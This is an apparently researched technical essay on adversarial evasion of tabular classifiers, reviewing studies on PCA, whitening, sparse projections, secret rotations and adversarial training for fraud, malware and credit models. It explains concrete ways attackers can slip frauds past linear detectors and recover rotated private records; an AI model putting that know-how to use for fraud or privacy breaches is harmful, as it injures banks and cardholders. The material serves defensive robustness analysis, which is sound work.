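An attack may change a model's prediction because it shifts the input in a direction to which the model is especially sensitive, or because almost any change of that size would alter the prediction. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, separated these effects by comparing the attack with random noise under the same L-infinity budget. They tested XGBoost and two tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that classify new rows using labelled examples supplied with them.

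On N-BaIoT, a dataset of traffic from household devices, the attack with a budget of 0.50 changed XGBoost's label for 64.7% of the rows it had classified correctly. Noise, the control, changed 26.1%, so the choice of direction added about 39 percentage points. For the foundation model TabICL on another dataset, CIC-IDS2017, the attack beat noise by 35 points at a budget of 0.05 but by less than one point at 0.50.

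The noise had the same budget as the attack but may have been smaller. Nassiri and colleagues drew each feature's change uniformly from between −ε and ε, so most changes were well below the limit. With 114 features and a budget of 0.50, this noise has a typical L2 length of 3.1, compared with 5.3 when every feature moves to the limit. Zaro's control moved every editable feature by the full budget, up or down at random, which matches FGSM more closely. At a budget of 0.5, the convolutional network detected 96.7% of attack flows under this control, compared with 22.0% under white-box PGD.

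Noise is an especially poor attack on a linear classifier. If all 114 weights had the same size, the best attack would lower the score by about 18 times the standard deviation of the score change caused by Nassiri and colleagues' noise. This noise is also equally likely to raise or lower the score, so it can push a flagged record below the threshold at most half the time, however large the budget. If noise hides more than half of a linear model's detections, the cause must be something else, such as clipping values to a permitted range or a mistake in the code.

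Nassiri and colleagues count every changed label in their rates, including harmless traffic that the model starts to flag, but a test of evasion should count only malicious records that the model stops flagging. Nassiri and colleagues also let the attack edit every feature without enforcing the rules of network traffic, and they warn that the altered rows may not correspond to traffic anyone could send. Comparing an attack with noise shows whether the direction of its changes matters, but not whether an intruder could make those changes.

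### How AURORA discounts implausible records

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* introduces AURORA, an open-source tool with a robustness score intended to reflect how realistic an attack is. The score gives less weight to successful attacks that changed the records a lot. Numerical changes are measured by their scaled L2 length. Each option of a categorical feature has its own column, set to 1 if chosen and 0 otherwise, so switching options changes two columns and adds 2 to the distance.

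The distance at which the discount begins is

T = 2 × (number of categorical features) + sum of |median| over the numerical features.

A success counts in full up to T. Its weight then falls linearly to 0.1 at 2T, and more slowly after that. At 10T, it is about 0.006.

The tool's demonstration used CatBoost, a tree model, to classify network flows from two numerical features and two categorical ones, protocol and connection state. An unconstrained attack changed 81.8% of the labels, but it moved the records a median distance of 147, compared with a T of about 4, and AURORA reduced its success rate to 0.12%. A version of the attack that kept one valid option per category changed 42.9% of the labels at a median distance of 4.0, and AURORA did not reduce its success rate.

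The rule correctly rejected records with absurd values here, but it is a poor measure of realism in general. The two categories contribute 4 of the 4.03 in T, so an attack can switch both the protocol and the connection state without penalty. AURORA doesn't check whether the new pair is possible, and some pairs aren't, such as a UDP flow that ends with a TCP reset. It penalises invalid categories only when the distance already exceeds T, so a flow with two protocols at once could still count in full.

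The rule could fail in the opposite way on standardised or PCA features. A table with no categories and medians close to zero would have a T close to zero. If T were 0.1 and an attack fooled the model on every record by moving one feature by 0.5, the rule would cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 1.4%. A fraud detector using V1 to V28 could therefore look safe only because its columns are centred.

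AURORA's overall score has another problem. It is 100 minus the average of three measures of attack success, but it discounts only two of them for distance. The third, the relative fall in accuracy, still counts invalid records in full. As a result, the CatBoost model scored 73 out of 100 against the strongest unconstrained attacks, instead of almost 100. It scored 13 against the strongest attacks suited to tables.

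The standard version of the score averages all the attacks, including those that fail. One of them, ZOO, estimates gradients by making tiny changes to the input, which usually leave a tree model's output unchanged. It never changed a CatBoost label, and this failure helped raise the standard score to 65 against attacks suited to tables. For a linear classifier, recall under the best feasible attack is more informative than this average and often easier to calculate.

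### Comparing what attackers can edit

How much a large negative weight helps an attacker depends on how easily they can control the feature's value. Such a weight on an Android permission helps any malware author who can request that permission, but on a cardholder's past spending it helps a fraudster only if they can find a suitable card.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) describes tests of added words, substituted words and obfuscation. Obfuscation can disguise the spelling of a suspicious word, so a spammer can effectively remove features as well as add them.

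Transformations may also remove an attacker's changes before they reach the model. Android detectors often keep only a fixed list of strings chosen during training. On one large dataset, Herzog and colleagues found that a list of 10,000 strings retained a median of 27% of an app's strings in the test period. Editing strings that are not on the list doesn't affect the score, just as changes along a dropped principal component don't.

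| Data | What the attacker can edit | Direction | Common transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam and phishing email | Words, spelling and links | Add freely; remove by rewording or disguising | Word presence, counts or TF-IDF |
| PDF malware | Extra content in the file | Mostly add | Keyword counts |
| Android malware | Permissions, code components and strings | Add easily; hide some | Presence or absence in a fixed list |
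| Network flows | Size, number and timing of packets sent | Up or down, if the attack still works | Totals, rates, logarithms and standardisation |
| Card payments | Amount, time and merchant | Up or down, but the amount can't be negative | Card history, standardisation and PCA |

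## Does transforming or anonymising the features protect the classifier?

A transformation could protect a linear classifier in two separate ways. It could change the classifier's geometry so that an attacker has to alter a record more to get it past the threshold, which would still help a bank whose model has leaked. A secret transformation could also hide which alteration works, but only until someone discovers the transformation.

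### Rotation and whitening

A full PCA rotation preserves L2 distances, so the L2 flipping budget is the same in the original fields as in the components.

L-infinity distances do change. Raising two fields by 1 each is a change of size 1 in the fields, but with component axes (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, it moves the first component by 1.41 and leaves the second unchanged. The earlier toy model has weights (1, 1) on these components, which gives composite weights of (1.41, 0) on the fields. The flagged payment that scores 1.12 therefore flips at an L-infinity budget of 0.56 in the components and 0.79 in the fields. With 28 components, the two budgets can differ by a factor of up to √28 = 5.3 in either direction for the same model.

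Whitening rotates the data and then divides each component by its standard deviation, so every component has a variance of 1. In the earlier example with variances of 1.8 and 0.2, a change of 1 along the low-variance axis becomes 2.24 after whitening, while the same change along the high-variance axis becomes 0.75. If the classifier gives both whitened features the same weight, an attacker can lower the score three times as much by moving along the low-variance axis as by moving the same distance along the high-variance axis.

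Standardising V1 to V28 in the Kaggle card data whitens them, because these columns are already uncorrelated. This magnifies V28 about six times relative to V1.

Whitening can also change the trained model. A support vector machine's training penalises the squared length of its weights, wᵀw. Bhagoji and colleagues show that training on Bx instead of x, for an invertible matrix B, is equivalent to training on x with a different penalty on the composite weights, wᵀ(BᵀB)⁻¹w. (Their printed formula has BBᵀ where BᵀB should stand.) They also propose "anti-whitening", which multiplies each component by a power of its standard deviation instead of dividing by it. For the two-axis example, the penalties on a squared weight of 1 are:

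| Transformation | High-variance axis | Low-variance axis |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | 1 | 1 |
| Whitening | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Anti-whitening, power 2 | 0.31 | 25 |
| Dropping the low-variance component | 1 | infinite |

Whitening lowers the regularisation penalty on large weights along low-variance directions, and anti-whitening raises it. A full rotation does not change the penalty, so the support vector machine makes the same decisions and gains no geometric protection. Without a penalty, no invertible transformation changes the best-fitting classifier.

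### Dropping low-variance components

A component that varies a tenth as much as another needs ten times the weight to have the same influence on the score. Bhagoji and colleagues found this pattern in a support vector machine trained on handwritten digits. Many low-variance components had large weights, although the first component had the largest because it was closely aligned with the difference between the class averages. The best L2 attack moves each component in proportion to its weight, so it relies heavily on the low-variance components with large weights. Dropping these components forces their weights to zero.

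Suppose frauds exceed genuine payments by 4 on average in component A and by 0.2 in component B. Within each class, the values are normally distributed and independent, with standard deviations of 2 for A and 0.14 for B. The best linear classifier gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 10. If the bank sets each version's threshold to flag 11% of genuine payments, recall is:

| L2 budget | A and B | A only |
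|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 73% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 61% |

The bank's classifier loses 11 points of ordinary recall but becomes much harder to evade. The bank might not accept that trade-off if few fraudsters can change component B.

Dropping low-variance components also helps less when their weights are small. In Verma and Dhar's model of the Kaggle data, V28 has the lowest variance but a weight of only 0.027. Dropping it would raise the L-infinity flipping budget by only 0.4% if the scores stayed the same. Keeping only the first ten components would remove V14 and V17, which together account for a sixth of the fall in score under attack, but the model also uses them to detect fraud.

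Dropping a component can even help a fraudster who controls only a few fields. In the toy model with weights (1, 1), the second component cancelled the amount's effect. Without that component, a fraudster can get a flagged payment of €213 past the classifier by cutting it to €66.

Dropping a component that never varies loses no information, but it can make a linear classifier more vulnerable to L-infinity attacks. Langenberg and colleagues prove that if all the data lie in a subspace, projecting the weights onto it leaves accuracy unchanged, and that L-infinity robustness doesn't worsen as long as the weights' ratio of L1 to L2 norm doesn't rise. But that ratio can rise. Suppose three fields hold the shares of a cardholder's spending in three categories, measured from their averages, so they always add up to 0. Weights of (1, 0, 0) become (0.67, −0.33, −0.33) after projection. Every genuine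 record keeps its score, but the L1 norm rises from 1 to 1.33, so the smallest L-infinity change that flips a decision shrinks by a quarter. The smallest L2 change that does so grows by 22%.

This kind of projection doesn't change a model trained with the usual squared penalty on its weights. The weight vector already lies in the subspace, because any component outside it would increase the penalty without improving the fit.

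### The 2017 test on digits and sensor data

Bhagoji and colleagues tested component dropping on linear support vector machines with two datasets. One contains 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The other contains 561 features computed from smartphone motion sensors, which the classifier uses to identify whether the wearer is walking, sitting or doing one of four other activities. The white-box attacker knew the PCA axes and used the composite weights to find the smallest L2 change that produced any wrong label. The success rate is the share of correctly classified records that the attack caused to be misclassified at a budget of 0.5.

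| Data | Components kept | Success without PCA | Success with PCA | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 80 | 99.04% | 19.75% | 91.52% → 90.64% |
| Sensors | 70 | 77.3% | 48.3% | 96.67% → 94.37% |

By these figures, accuracy on the digits falls by 0.9 points, though the drop is listed as 0.22% in a summary table in the same paper. On the sensor data, accuracy falls by 2.3 points, with a much smaller gain in robustness.

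Larger changes still fooled the classifier. The budget needed to fool it on half of the digits rose from 0.16 to 0.95, but a budget of 1.3 fooled a version with 40 components about two thirds of the time. Bhagoji and colleagues say they aimed to push adversarial examples further from the originals, not to make them hard to find. On the sensor data, the budget for a 90% success rate rose from 0.65 to 0.93, an increase of 43%, although they call it a doubling.

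The sensor result is probably the better guide to tabular data, since its columns are also computed from underlying measurements. Neither test closely resembles fraud detection, because the classes were much more balanced, any wrong label counted as a success, and the attacker could change every feature. A bank can measure how PCA would affect its own model by training with and without the dropped components, then comparing recall at the same attack budget and number of false alarms.

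Anti-whitening did slightly better than dropping components in a test on a neural network. At an L2 budget of 1.5, a one-step gradient attack succeeded 72.4% of the time with no defence, 39.2% with only 40 components kept and 34.4% with anti-whitening. Anti-whitening also gave higher accuracy without an attack, at 97.3% compared with 96.7%. Bhagoji and colleagues suggest this is because the classifier can still use low-variance components when they are useful enough to justify the penalty.

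### Attackers who don't know about the PCA

PCA seemed to protect the classifier even better when the attacker didn't know about it. On the digits, it reduced the attack's success rate at a budget of 0.5 from 99% to 2%, whereas an informed attacker succeeded 19.75% of the time. At a budget of 1.0, it reduced the uninformed attacker's success rate from 100% to 3.4%.

The uninformed attacker designs the attack against a support vector machine trained on all the pixels, which puts large weights on low-variance directions. The attack therefore uses much of its budget on changes that the PCA step discards. In the two-component example, an attacker who believes the weights are (1, 10) and has a budget of 0.3 lowers B by 0.299 and A by 0.03. Once the bank drops B, the score falls by only 0.03, a tenth of the reduction possible with the same budget.

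The discarded share depends on how many components the bank keeps. With 331 components, which retain 99% of the variance in the digits, the uninformed attack still succeeded 56.7% of the time at a budget of 1.0, compared with 5.9% with 100 components.

This filtering works only if the attacker changes the record before the PCA step. Fok and colleagues edited V1 to V28 directly, so their changes reached the classifier unfiltered.

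### Does PCA fail against informed attackers?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) concludes that the PCA defence is not secure against white-box attacks. It reports results for 26 small neural networks trained on the digits, using between 9 and 784 components. The network that was hardest to fool used 25 components, and fooling it took changes nearly three times as large as fooling the one that used all 784. However, almost any undefended convolutional network, a type designed for images, needed even larger changes and was more accurate. Projecting the images onto the leading components before giving them to a convolutional network did not make it more robust.

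These results are compatible with those of Bhagoji and colleagues, who also found only a marginal gain from PCA for a convolutional network. PCA made linear models harder to fool, but the convolutional network was already more robust without it. A bank that has to use a linear model should compare PCA with other ways of training one.

Lo, Oza and Patel (2021) write in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* that several defences based on transforming images fail against white-box attacks. If failure means that attacks still exist, every linear classifier with a non-zero weight on an unrestricted feature fails. The more useful measure is how far the attacker has to move the record. PCA increased that distance about sixfold for a linear support vector machine on the digits.

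### A less favourable result on malware

*On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports little benefit from PCA on malware data with 16 classes and more than 260 standardised features. The study compared PCA with three methods of selecting columns, including permutation importance, which shuffles each column in turn and ranks it by how much the model's performance drops.

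For a support vector machine under attack at prediction time, PCA reduced the loss of accuracy only slightly, but it slightly increased the loss of macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages over the classes. Permutation importance gave the largest and most consistent improvements. Macro-F1 gives rare and common classes equal weight, so its larger loss with PCA may mean that PCA discarded information about rare classes. The same could happen with fraud, because frauds are too rare to have much influence on which directions PCA keeps.

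The attack was unusual, though, because it adds the same number to every feature of every record. The software tries 1,000 values between −ε and ε, with ε set to 0.25 or 0.5, and keeps the one that most increases the average loss of several classifiers. This changes a linear classifier's score by that number times the sum of the weights, so it has no effect if the weights add up to zero. In the earlier three-feature model, with weights (2, −1, 0.5), a budget of 1 lowers the score by 1.5, compared with 3.5 for FGSM.

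Column selection may also work better than PCA against this attack, which adds the same number to every feature. If most features tend to rise together, the attack shifts the data in a direction close to the first principal axis, which PCA always keeps. Column selection removes the added number from every column it discards. Meymani and Razavi-Far do not test this explanation or say whether their support vector machine was linear.

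Meymani and Razavi-Far's "mitigation score" is the accuracy lost to an attack before reducing the features minus the accuracy lost afterwards. Suppose an attack cuts accuracy from 90% to 60% on the full data and from 50% to 40% on the reduced data. The mitigation score is +20 points, although the reduced model is less accurate both with and without the attack. They acknowledge that the score measures relative improvement, so a reader also needs the accuracy under attack.

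### Sparse projections

An ordinary principal component usually combines all the fields, while sparse PCA builds each component from a small subset. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) derives the usual perturbation budget needed to flip a prediction from the dual norm of the composite weights, and argues that sparse components make this norm smaller.

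A component of length 1 that combines 100 fields equally has coefficients of 0.1 and an L1 norm of 10. If it combines only five fields equally, the coefficients are 0.45 and the L1 norm is 2.24. With the same score and a weight of 1 on the component, an L-infinity attack needs a budget 4.5 times as large against the five-field component.

The L2 norm is 1 with or without sparsity, so the L2 budget doesn't change. Steunou and colleagues claim that sparsity reduces this norm too, but their version of sparse PCA scales every component to length 1, so setting some coefficients to zero makes the others larger.

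Their experiments fit this distinction fairly well. On the digits, FGSM with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 reduced a small neural network's accuracy to below 80% with ordinary PCA, while accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse PCA. At 0.2, accuracy was near chance with ordinary PCA and about 70% with sparse PCA. Under L2 attacks on the digits, the two performed similarly until the changes became larger. The experiments used only images and did not include a linear classifier.

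Another defence makes each input sparse, rather than the projection. In *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (2018), a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s was 98.2% accurate without an attack and 0% accurate under a white-box attack with a budget of 0.25. With a front end that reduced each image to a 2%-sparse version, accuracy was 98.6% without an attack and 94.6% under the attack. The benefit shrank as the front end kept more of the image.

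A follow-up, *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018), proves that with high probability such a front end reduces an attack's effect on a linear classifier by a factor of roughly K/N, where K is the number of non-zero values needed to describe the input and N is the input's dimension. When K/N is 2%, the effect falls to about a fiftieth. The proof assumes that the weights are randomly distributed and that a few values can describe the input, as with pen strokes on a blank background. The possible reduction is much smaller for a payment with 30 features, since 2% of 30 is less than one feature.

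### Recovering a secret rotation

Some data owners rotate their records with a secret matrix before publishing them. Methods that depend only on L2 distances, such as many kinds of clustering, then give the same results as on the original data. Privacy researchers have studied how well the rotation hides the records.

Liu, Giannella and Kargupta (2006), in *An Attacker’s View of Distance Preserving Maps for Privacy Preserving Data Mining*, show that an attacker who knows enough original records and their published versions can solve for the rotation exactly. With n fields, n linearly independent records are enough. For example, suppose the record (3, 1) appears as (2.83, 1.41) and (1, 2) appears as (2.12, −0.71). The coefficients a₁ and a₂ of the first published column satisfy

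3a₁ + a₂ = 2.83 and a₁ + 2a₂ = 2.12,

so both are 0.71. The second column gives 0.71 and −0.71 in the same way. If the owner also subtracted unknown means, as PCA does, the attacker needs one more record.

The attacker may not know which published row belongs to which record. *Breaching Euclidean Distance-Preserving Data Perturbation Using Few Known Inputs* (Giannella, Liu and Kargupta, 2009) solves this by using the lengths and distances that the rotation preserves. The record (3, 1) has a length of about 3.16, so its published row must have that length too, and the distances between known records narrow the choice further. Members of the public could supply the known records by pooling their own data.

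An attacker can expose someone's record using fewer known records than the data has fields. Giannella and colleagues count a privacy breach when the L2 error of the attacker's estimate is within a chosen percentage of the original record's L2 norm. On a dataset with 16 fields and 18,668 records, four known records let the attacker estimate another with less than 7% error, with a probability above 0.8. This result applies to the most exposed record, which the attacker can identify in advance. It doesn't mean that four records reveal the whole rotation. On simulated data with 100 fields, the attack needed about 60 known records.

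An attacker can also recover the original data without knowing the record of anyone in the published data. Liu and colleagues assume the attacker has a separate sample from the same population. The attacker computes the principal axes of the sample and of the published data, then matches them in order of variance. Each axis could point either way, so the attacker chooses the directions that make the two datasets look most alike. In a test on age, education and working hours from US census data, a sample 5% the size of the published data was enough to recover close approximations of the original values.

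This method can fail when two axes have nearly equal variances, because small errors in the sample can swap them. If the data look the same after an axis is reversed, the attacker can't tell which direction is right. Trying every combination of directions for 28 axes would mean testing 2²⁸, or about 268 million, possibilities.

PCA is easier to undo in this way than a random rotation because the data determine its axes. Someone with a comparable sample can estimate U by running PCA on that sample, without computing any axes from the published table. If a component's values are skewed to one side, that person can also determine the axis's direction by comparing the skew in the sample and the table, without testing combinations.

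The difficulty of obtaining suitable records protects the Kaggle data better than the rotation does. Either approach needs records in the form that went into the PCA, and the owners have not published that form. Cardholders know what they paid, but not how the bank encoded the merchant or averaged their past spending. A sample from another bank might have different fields and axes.

### Privacy is not robustness

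A fraudster doesn't need to recover the rotation to evade the classifier, because the query attacks described earlier work without it.

*Disclosure Risks of Distance Preserving Data Transformations* cites Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system's security should depend only on a key that its owner can easily replace. Replacing a secret rotation, unlike replacing such a key, does nothing to stop evasion. If a bank chooses a new rotation and retrains a support vector machine with the same penalty, the weights on the components change but the composite weights on the original fields stay the same, so a fraudster who has learned that smaller payments go through can keep making them.

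Keeping the transformation secret makes some attacks harder, since stolen weights on V1 to V28 are of little use without it. But the fraudster may need only a small part of the transformation. If two known records differ only in the amount, the fraudster can subtract one transformed row from the other and divide by the difference in amount to get the amount's coefficient in every component. They can then combine these coefficients with the stolen weights to calculate the amount's composite weight.

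Some transformations improve privacy but reduce robustness, or the reverse. Whitening the data before applying a random rotation gives every axis the same variance, so an attacker can't match axes by variance, but it also tends to produce large weights, which make evasion easier. Sparse components can make L-infinity attacks harder, but a column built from five fields reveals more about each field than one built from a hundred.

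## Which training methods make a linear classifier harder to evade?

Adversarial training fits a model to records altered to increase its loss as much as possible. For a neural network, the software has to search for these alterations at every training step and may miss the worst ones. For a linear classifier, a formula gives the worst case exactly, so a developer can include that formula in the training loss.

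### The exact worst-case loss

Let y be 1 for a fraudulent payment and −1 for a genuine one. The logistic loss used earlier then shortens to log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))). The margin, y(w·x + b), is positive when the record is on the correct side of a threshold of 0.

The loss rises as the margin falls, so the worst perturbation is the one that lowers the margin most. With a budget of ε, that fall is ε‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the weights. This gives

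worst-case loss = log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖\*)).

Ribeiro and colleagues prove the corresponding result for convex losses in general. In the earlier three-feature model, the fraud that scores 3.5 has an ordinary loss of 0.03. Its worst-case loss is 0.16 with an L-infinity budget of 0.5, and 0.69 with a budget of 1, which is enough to bring its score to the threshold. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average worst-case loss. This average is convex, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

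Fraudsters alter only frauds, so a bank can leave out the ε term for genuine payments when training. The resulting weights are the same as those from training against attacks on both classes with half the budget, but the constant b is higher by ε‖w‖\*/2. Raising b has the same effect as lowering the cut-off, so the bank could have got part of the gain in recall without retraining.

The earlier example with components A and B shows what the new weights achieve. Ordinary training gives A a weight of 1 and B, which varies very little, a weight of 10. Minimising the worst-case loss for frauds with an L2 budget of 0.3 gives weights of 0.94 and 0.74. If each model flags 11% of genuine payments, recall is:

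| L2 budget of the attack | Ordinary training | Worst-case training | Dropping B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 80% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 75% | 73% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 59% | 61% |

Worst-case training does better than dropping the component, both without an attack and at the attack budget it was designed for, because it keeps some of the information in B. At a larger budget of 1, it does slightly worse.

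### How this differs from ordinary regularisation

Ordinary regularisation adds a penalty such as λ‖w‖ to the total loss. The worst-case loss puts the penalty inside each record's loss, so its strength varies by record. A small increase in the dual norm of the weights raises a record's loss by that increase times ε times the probability the model assigns to the wrong label under attack. This probability is 0.5 for a record that the attack moves to the decision threshold, and 0.03 for one that still has a margin of 3.5 after the attack.

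The penalty can therefore disappear altogether if some boundary separates the two classes even after the attack. Multiplying all the weights and the constant by a large number then brings every worst-case loss close to zero, so the loss doesn't stop the weights from growing, whereas an ordinary penalty would. Very large weights also cause the rounding problem that makes gradients vanish in attack software, so a developer may want to keep a small ordinary penalty.

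If the attack budget ε assumed in training is too large, the best weights are all zero and the classifier ignores its features. When the attack applies to both classes, this happens once ε reaches half the distance between the average fraudulent payment and the average genuine one, measured in the norm that defines the budget. At that point the attacker can make the two averages coincide. Ribeiro and colleagues give a similar threshold for linear regression.

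With an L-infinity budget of ε, adversarial training sets a feature's weight to zero if the feature's weighted averages for frauds and genuine payments differ by less than 2ε. These averages weight each record by the model's probability of misclassifying it under attack. *Adversarial Learning and Explainability in Structured Datasets* (Chalasani, Sadagopan and colleagues, 2018) reports this kind of effect in logistic regression, where adversarial training shrank the weights of weakly predictive and non-predictive features more efficiently than ordinary training did.

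Adversarial training can still give results much like those of ordinary regularisation. In a regression on 442 diabetes patients, Ribeiro and colleagues found that L-infinity adversarial training gave almost the same coefficients as Lasso, which penalises the L1 norm. The L2 version resembled ridge regression, which penalises the squared L2 norm. But ε has the same units as the features, so a bank can set it based on how much fraudsters can change them. The regularisation strength λ has no such meaning, and developers usually tune it for accuracy on unaltered data.

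#### The attack hidden in a support vector machine

A penalty outside the loss protects against a different attack, in which the attacker has one budget to share among all the training records. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) restates a theorem that Xu and colleagues proved in 2009 for the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin). If no boundary separates the data perfectly, adding c‖w‖ to the total hinge loss is equivalent to training against such an attacker with a total budget of c.

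This attacker can maximise the total loss by using the whole budget on one record whose margin is already below 1, which raises the loss by c‖w‖. Real evasion attacks don't share a budget, because one fraudster's changes to a payment don't limit the changes others can make. With a separate budget for each record, the hinge loss becomes max(0, 1 − margin + ε‖w‖\*), and the penalty is again inside the max.

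#### Faster algorithms

A developer can minimise the worst-case loss by computing an FGSM attack at every training step, because FGSM finds the worst-case L-infinity attack on a linear model exactly. This method converges slowly, partly because the worst-case loss includes the L1 norm of the weights, which is not differentiable where any weight is zero. General-purpose convex solvers are accurate but become very slow with many features.

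Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, make the loss smooth by replacing ε‖w‖\* with a new variable that must be at least ε‖w‖\*. After each gradient step, the algorithm projects the weights and the new variable to the nearest values that meet this requirement.

The guaranteed error after k steps falls in proportion to 1/k, or 1/k² with momentum, compared with 1/√k for FGSM training. Reducing it by a factor of 100 therefore takes about 100 times as many steps, or 10 times as many with momentum, compared with 10,000 times as many for FGSM training.

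For regression they use a different algorithm, which finished in under five minutes on genetic data from 504 lines of wheat, while a general-purpose solver had not converged after a day. A fraud model with 30 columns is a much smaller problem in this respect.

### Why certification is exact

A certificate of robustness is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change a record's label. For a linear classifier, a flagged fraud has this certificate if its score exceeds the threshold by more than ε‖w‖\*. Otherwise, some perturbation within the budget brings the score down to the threshold or below, so every robust record passes this test.

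With a linear classifier, the share of test frauds with a certificate is exactly the recall under the best attack. This recall can rarely be computed exactly for a neural network. If PGD fails to change a label, a stronger attack may still succeed, and methods that prove robustness often rely on loose bounds, so they can fail to certify records that no allowed attack could flip.

The certificate is realistic only if the attack it assumes is realistic. If the fraudster controls only some original fields, the dual norm should cover only the composite weights on those fields, and a developer can use this smaller norm in training too. In the toy model where the score depends only on last month's declined payments, the penalty for a fraudster who controls only the amount would be zero. Penalising the weights on the rotated features instead would reduce accuracy without stopping any attack the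 fraudster could carry out.

### Sparse or evenly spread weights?

Some researchers recommend spreading weight evenly over many features, so that an attacker has to change more of them. Others find that sparse weights, most of which are zero, make a classifier more robust. Both can be right, because the best choice depends on the attack.

Suppose nine features are equally informative. One model uses a single feature with a weight of 3, and another uses all nine with a weight of 1 each. Both give a certain fraud a score of 3, with a threshold of 0. The budgets needed to flip its label are:

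| Weights | L-infinity budget | L2 budget | L1 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight of 3, eight of 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nine weights of 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 3 |

The model with even weights is three times as easy to evade when the attacker can change every feature slightly, but three times as hard when the attacker is limited in the total change and can put it all into one feature. The right penalty is the dual of the norm that limits the attack, which is the L1 norm of the weights for L-infinity attacks and the largest absolute weight for L1 attacks. An L1 penalty tends to produce sparse weights, while a penalty on the largest weight tends to produce even ones.

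Demontis and colleagues tested this on spam and malicious PDF files, using support vector machines with five penalties. Each experiment used 500 legitimate and 500 malicious samples, half for training and half for testing, and they averaged the results over five repetitions. The spam attack could add or remove any of 200 words, while the PDF attack could only increase the counts of 114 keywords. As expected from the theory, the support vector machine that penalised the largest weight lost performance most slowly as the attacker changed more features.

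They measured evenness as the L1 norm of the weights divided by the number of features times the largest absolute weight. Evenness is 1 if all weights have the same size and 1/9 for the single-weight model above. This measure was misleading on the PDF data because one of the more secure machines scored lower than the standard machine. The attacker could only raise feature values, so only the negative weights mattered, but the measure also counts positive weights.

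In the Android results described earlier, bounding the weights of the malware detector Drebin made evasion take about six times as many changes, but every app still evaded detection.

Demontis and colleagues also propose an "octagonal" penalty, (1 − ρ) times the L1 norm plus ρ times the largest absolute weight. They present it as a compromise between security and sparsity, since sparse models need less processing and memory. It also corresponds to an attacker who can change every feature slightly and concentrate an additional L1 budget on a few. A bank worried about both kinds of change can set the two parts of the penalty separately.

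A card fraudster usually controls a few fields, such as the amount and the merchant, and can change them a lot. This favours even weights on the original fields. But changing one field can move many principal components at once, so even weights on V1 to V28 don't guarantee even composite weights on the original fields.

### The Lending Club experiment

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* tested adversarial training on logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer. The data covered 396,030 loans from Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer lender, about a fifth of which defaulted. The attacks were meant to make defaulted loans look like repaid ones.

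FGSM, PGD and DeepFool could alter only four numbers that an applicant might misreport: annual income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving credit balance and the share of available credit in use. The study scaled each column to run from 0 to 1 and gave FGSM and PGD a budget of 0.1. It removed implausible values before scaling but doesn't list the cutoffs it used. If the highest income in the data, $8.7 million, was kept, a step of 0.1 would have added about $870,000 to an applicant's income.

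A fourth attack, salt-and-pepper noise, randomly set some of these numbers to their minimum or maximum and could also change the loan's purpose and the applicant's postcode.

For the adversarially trained models, a fifth of the training examples were altered records. These are the shares of defaults that logistic regression detected, averaged over five splits of the data:

| Training data | No attack | FGSM or PGD | DeepFool | Noise |
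|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.758 | 0.650 | 0.562 | 0.737 |
| With FGSM | 0.710 | 0.868 | 0.745 | 0.687 |
| With PGD | 0.745 | 0.899 | 0.768 | 0.722 |
| With DeepFool | 0.765 | 0.813 | 0.768 | 0.741 |
| With noise | 0.753 | 0.650 | 0.599 | 0.729 |
| With all four | 0.746 | 0.834 | 0.759 | 0.722 |

FGSM and PGD gave identical results on every version of the logistic regression. This is expected on a linear model when PGD's steps can together cover the full perturbation budget, and here 40 steps of 0.01 could cover four times that budget.

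#### Better under attack than without it

After FGSM training, the model detected 71% of defaults when applicants told the truth and 87% when they used the attack. Each test set had about 12,300 defaults, so the model detected roughly 1,950 more of them when applicants used the attack.

According to the study, FGSM shifts the four features by a fixed amount, and the retrained model learns to recognise the shift. On a linear model, FGSM adds the same four numbers to every defaulter's record. Suppose the original model treats a high income as a good sign, so the attack raises every defaulter's income. A model trained on those records can learn that a very high income is a sign of default, and it will then catch anyone who repeats the old attack.

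An attacker who knew the new weights would instead compute a new FGSM attack, moving each feature against the sign of its new weight. This can lower a default's score or leave it unchanged, but never raise it, so recall under the attack can't exceed recall without it. The study doesn't report whether the attacks were recomputed for each retrained model, but the rise in recall from 0.710 to 0.868 rules out a correctly recomputed attack on the logistic regression. The altered test records must have been computed from other weights, most likely those of the original model.

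The results therefore measure resistance to an outdated attack. Against a current one, the retrained model may be weaker than the original. If adding the old shift raises every default's score, subtracting it lowers every score by the same amount. Assuming the scores of defaults are roughly normal and no limits on the four features restrict the shift, the reversed attack would cut recall from 0.710 to about 0.50. The original model, which had no adversarial training, had a recall of 0.650 under its own FGSM attack.

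The study describes the gain from DeepFool training as "genuine boundary hardening", because DeepFool makes the smallest change that crosses the boundary. The same objection applies, since recall was slightly higher under DeepFool (0.768) than without an attack (0.765). DeepFool has no fixed budget, so on a linear model with unrestricted features it should make the classifier miss every default, yet recall on the original model was still 0.562 under the attack. Limits on the feature values could explain this, or the perturbations may have been computed on a different model.

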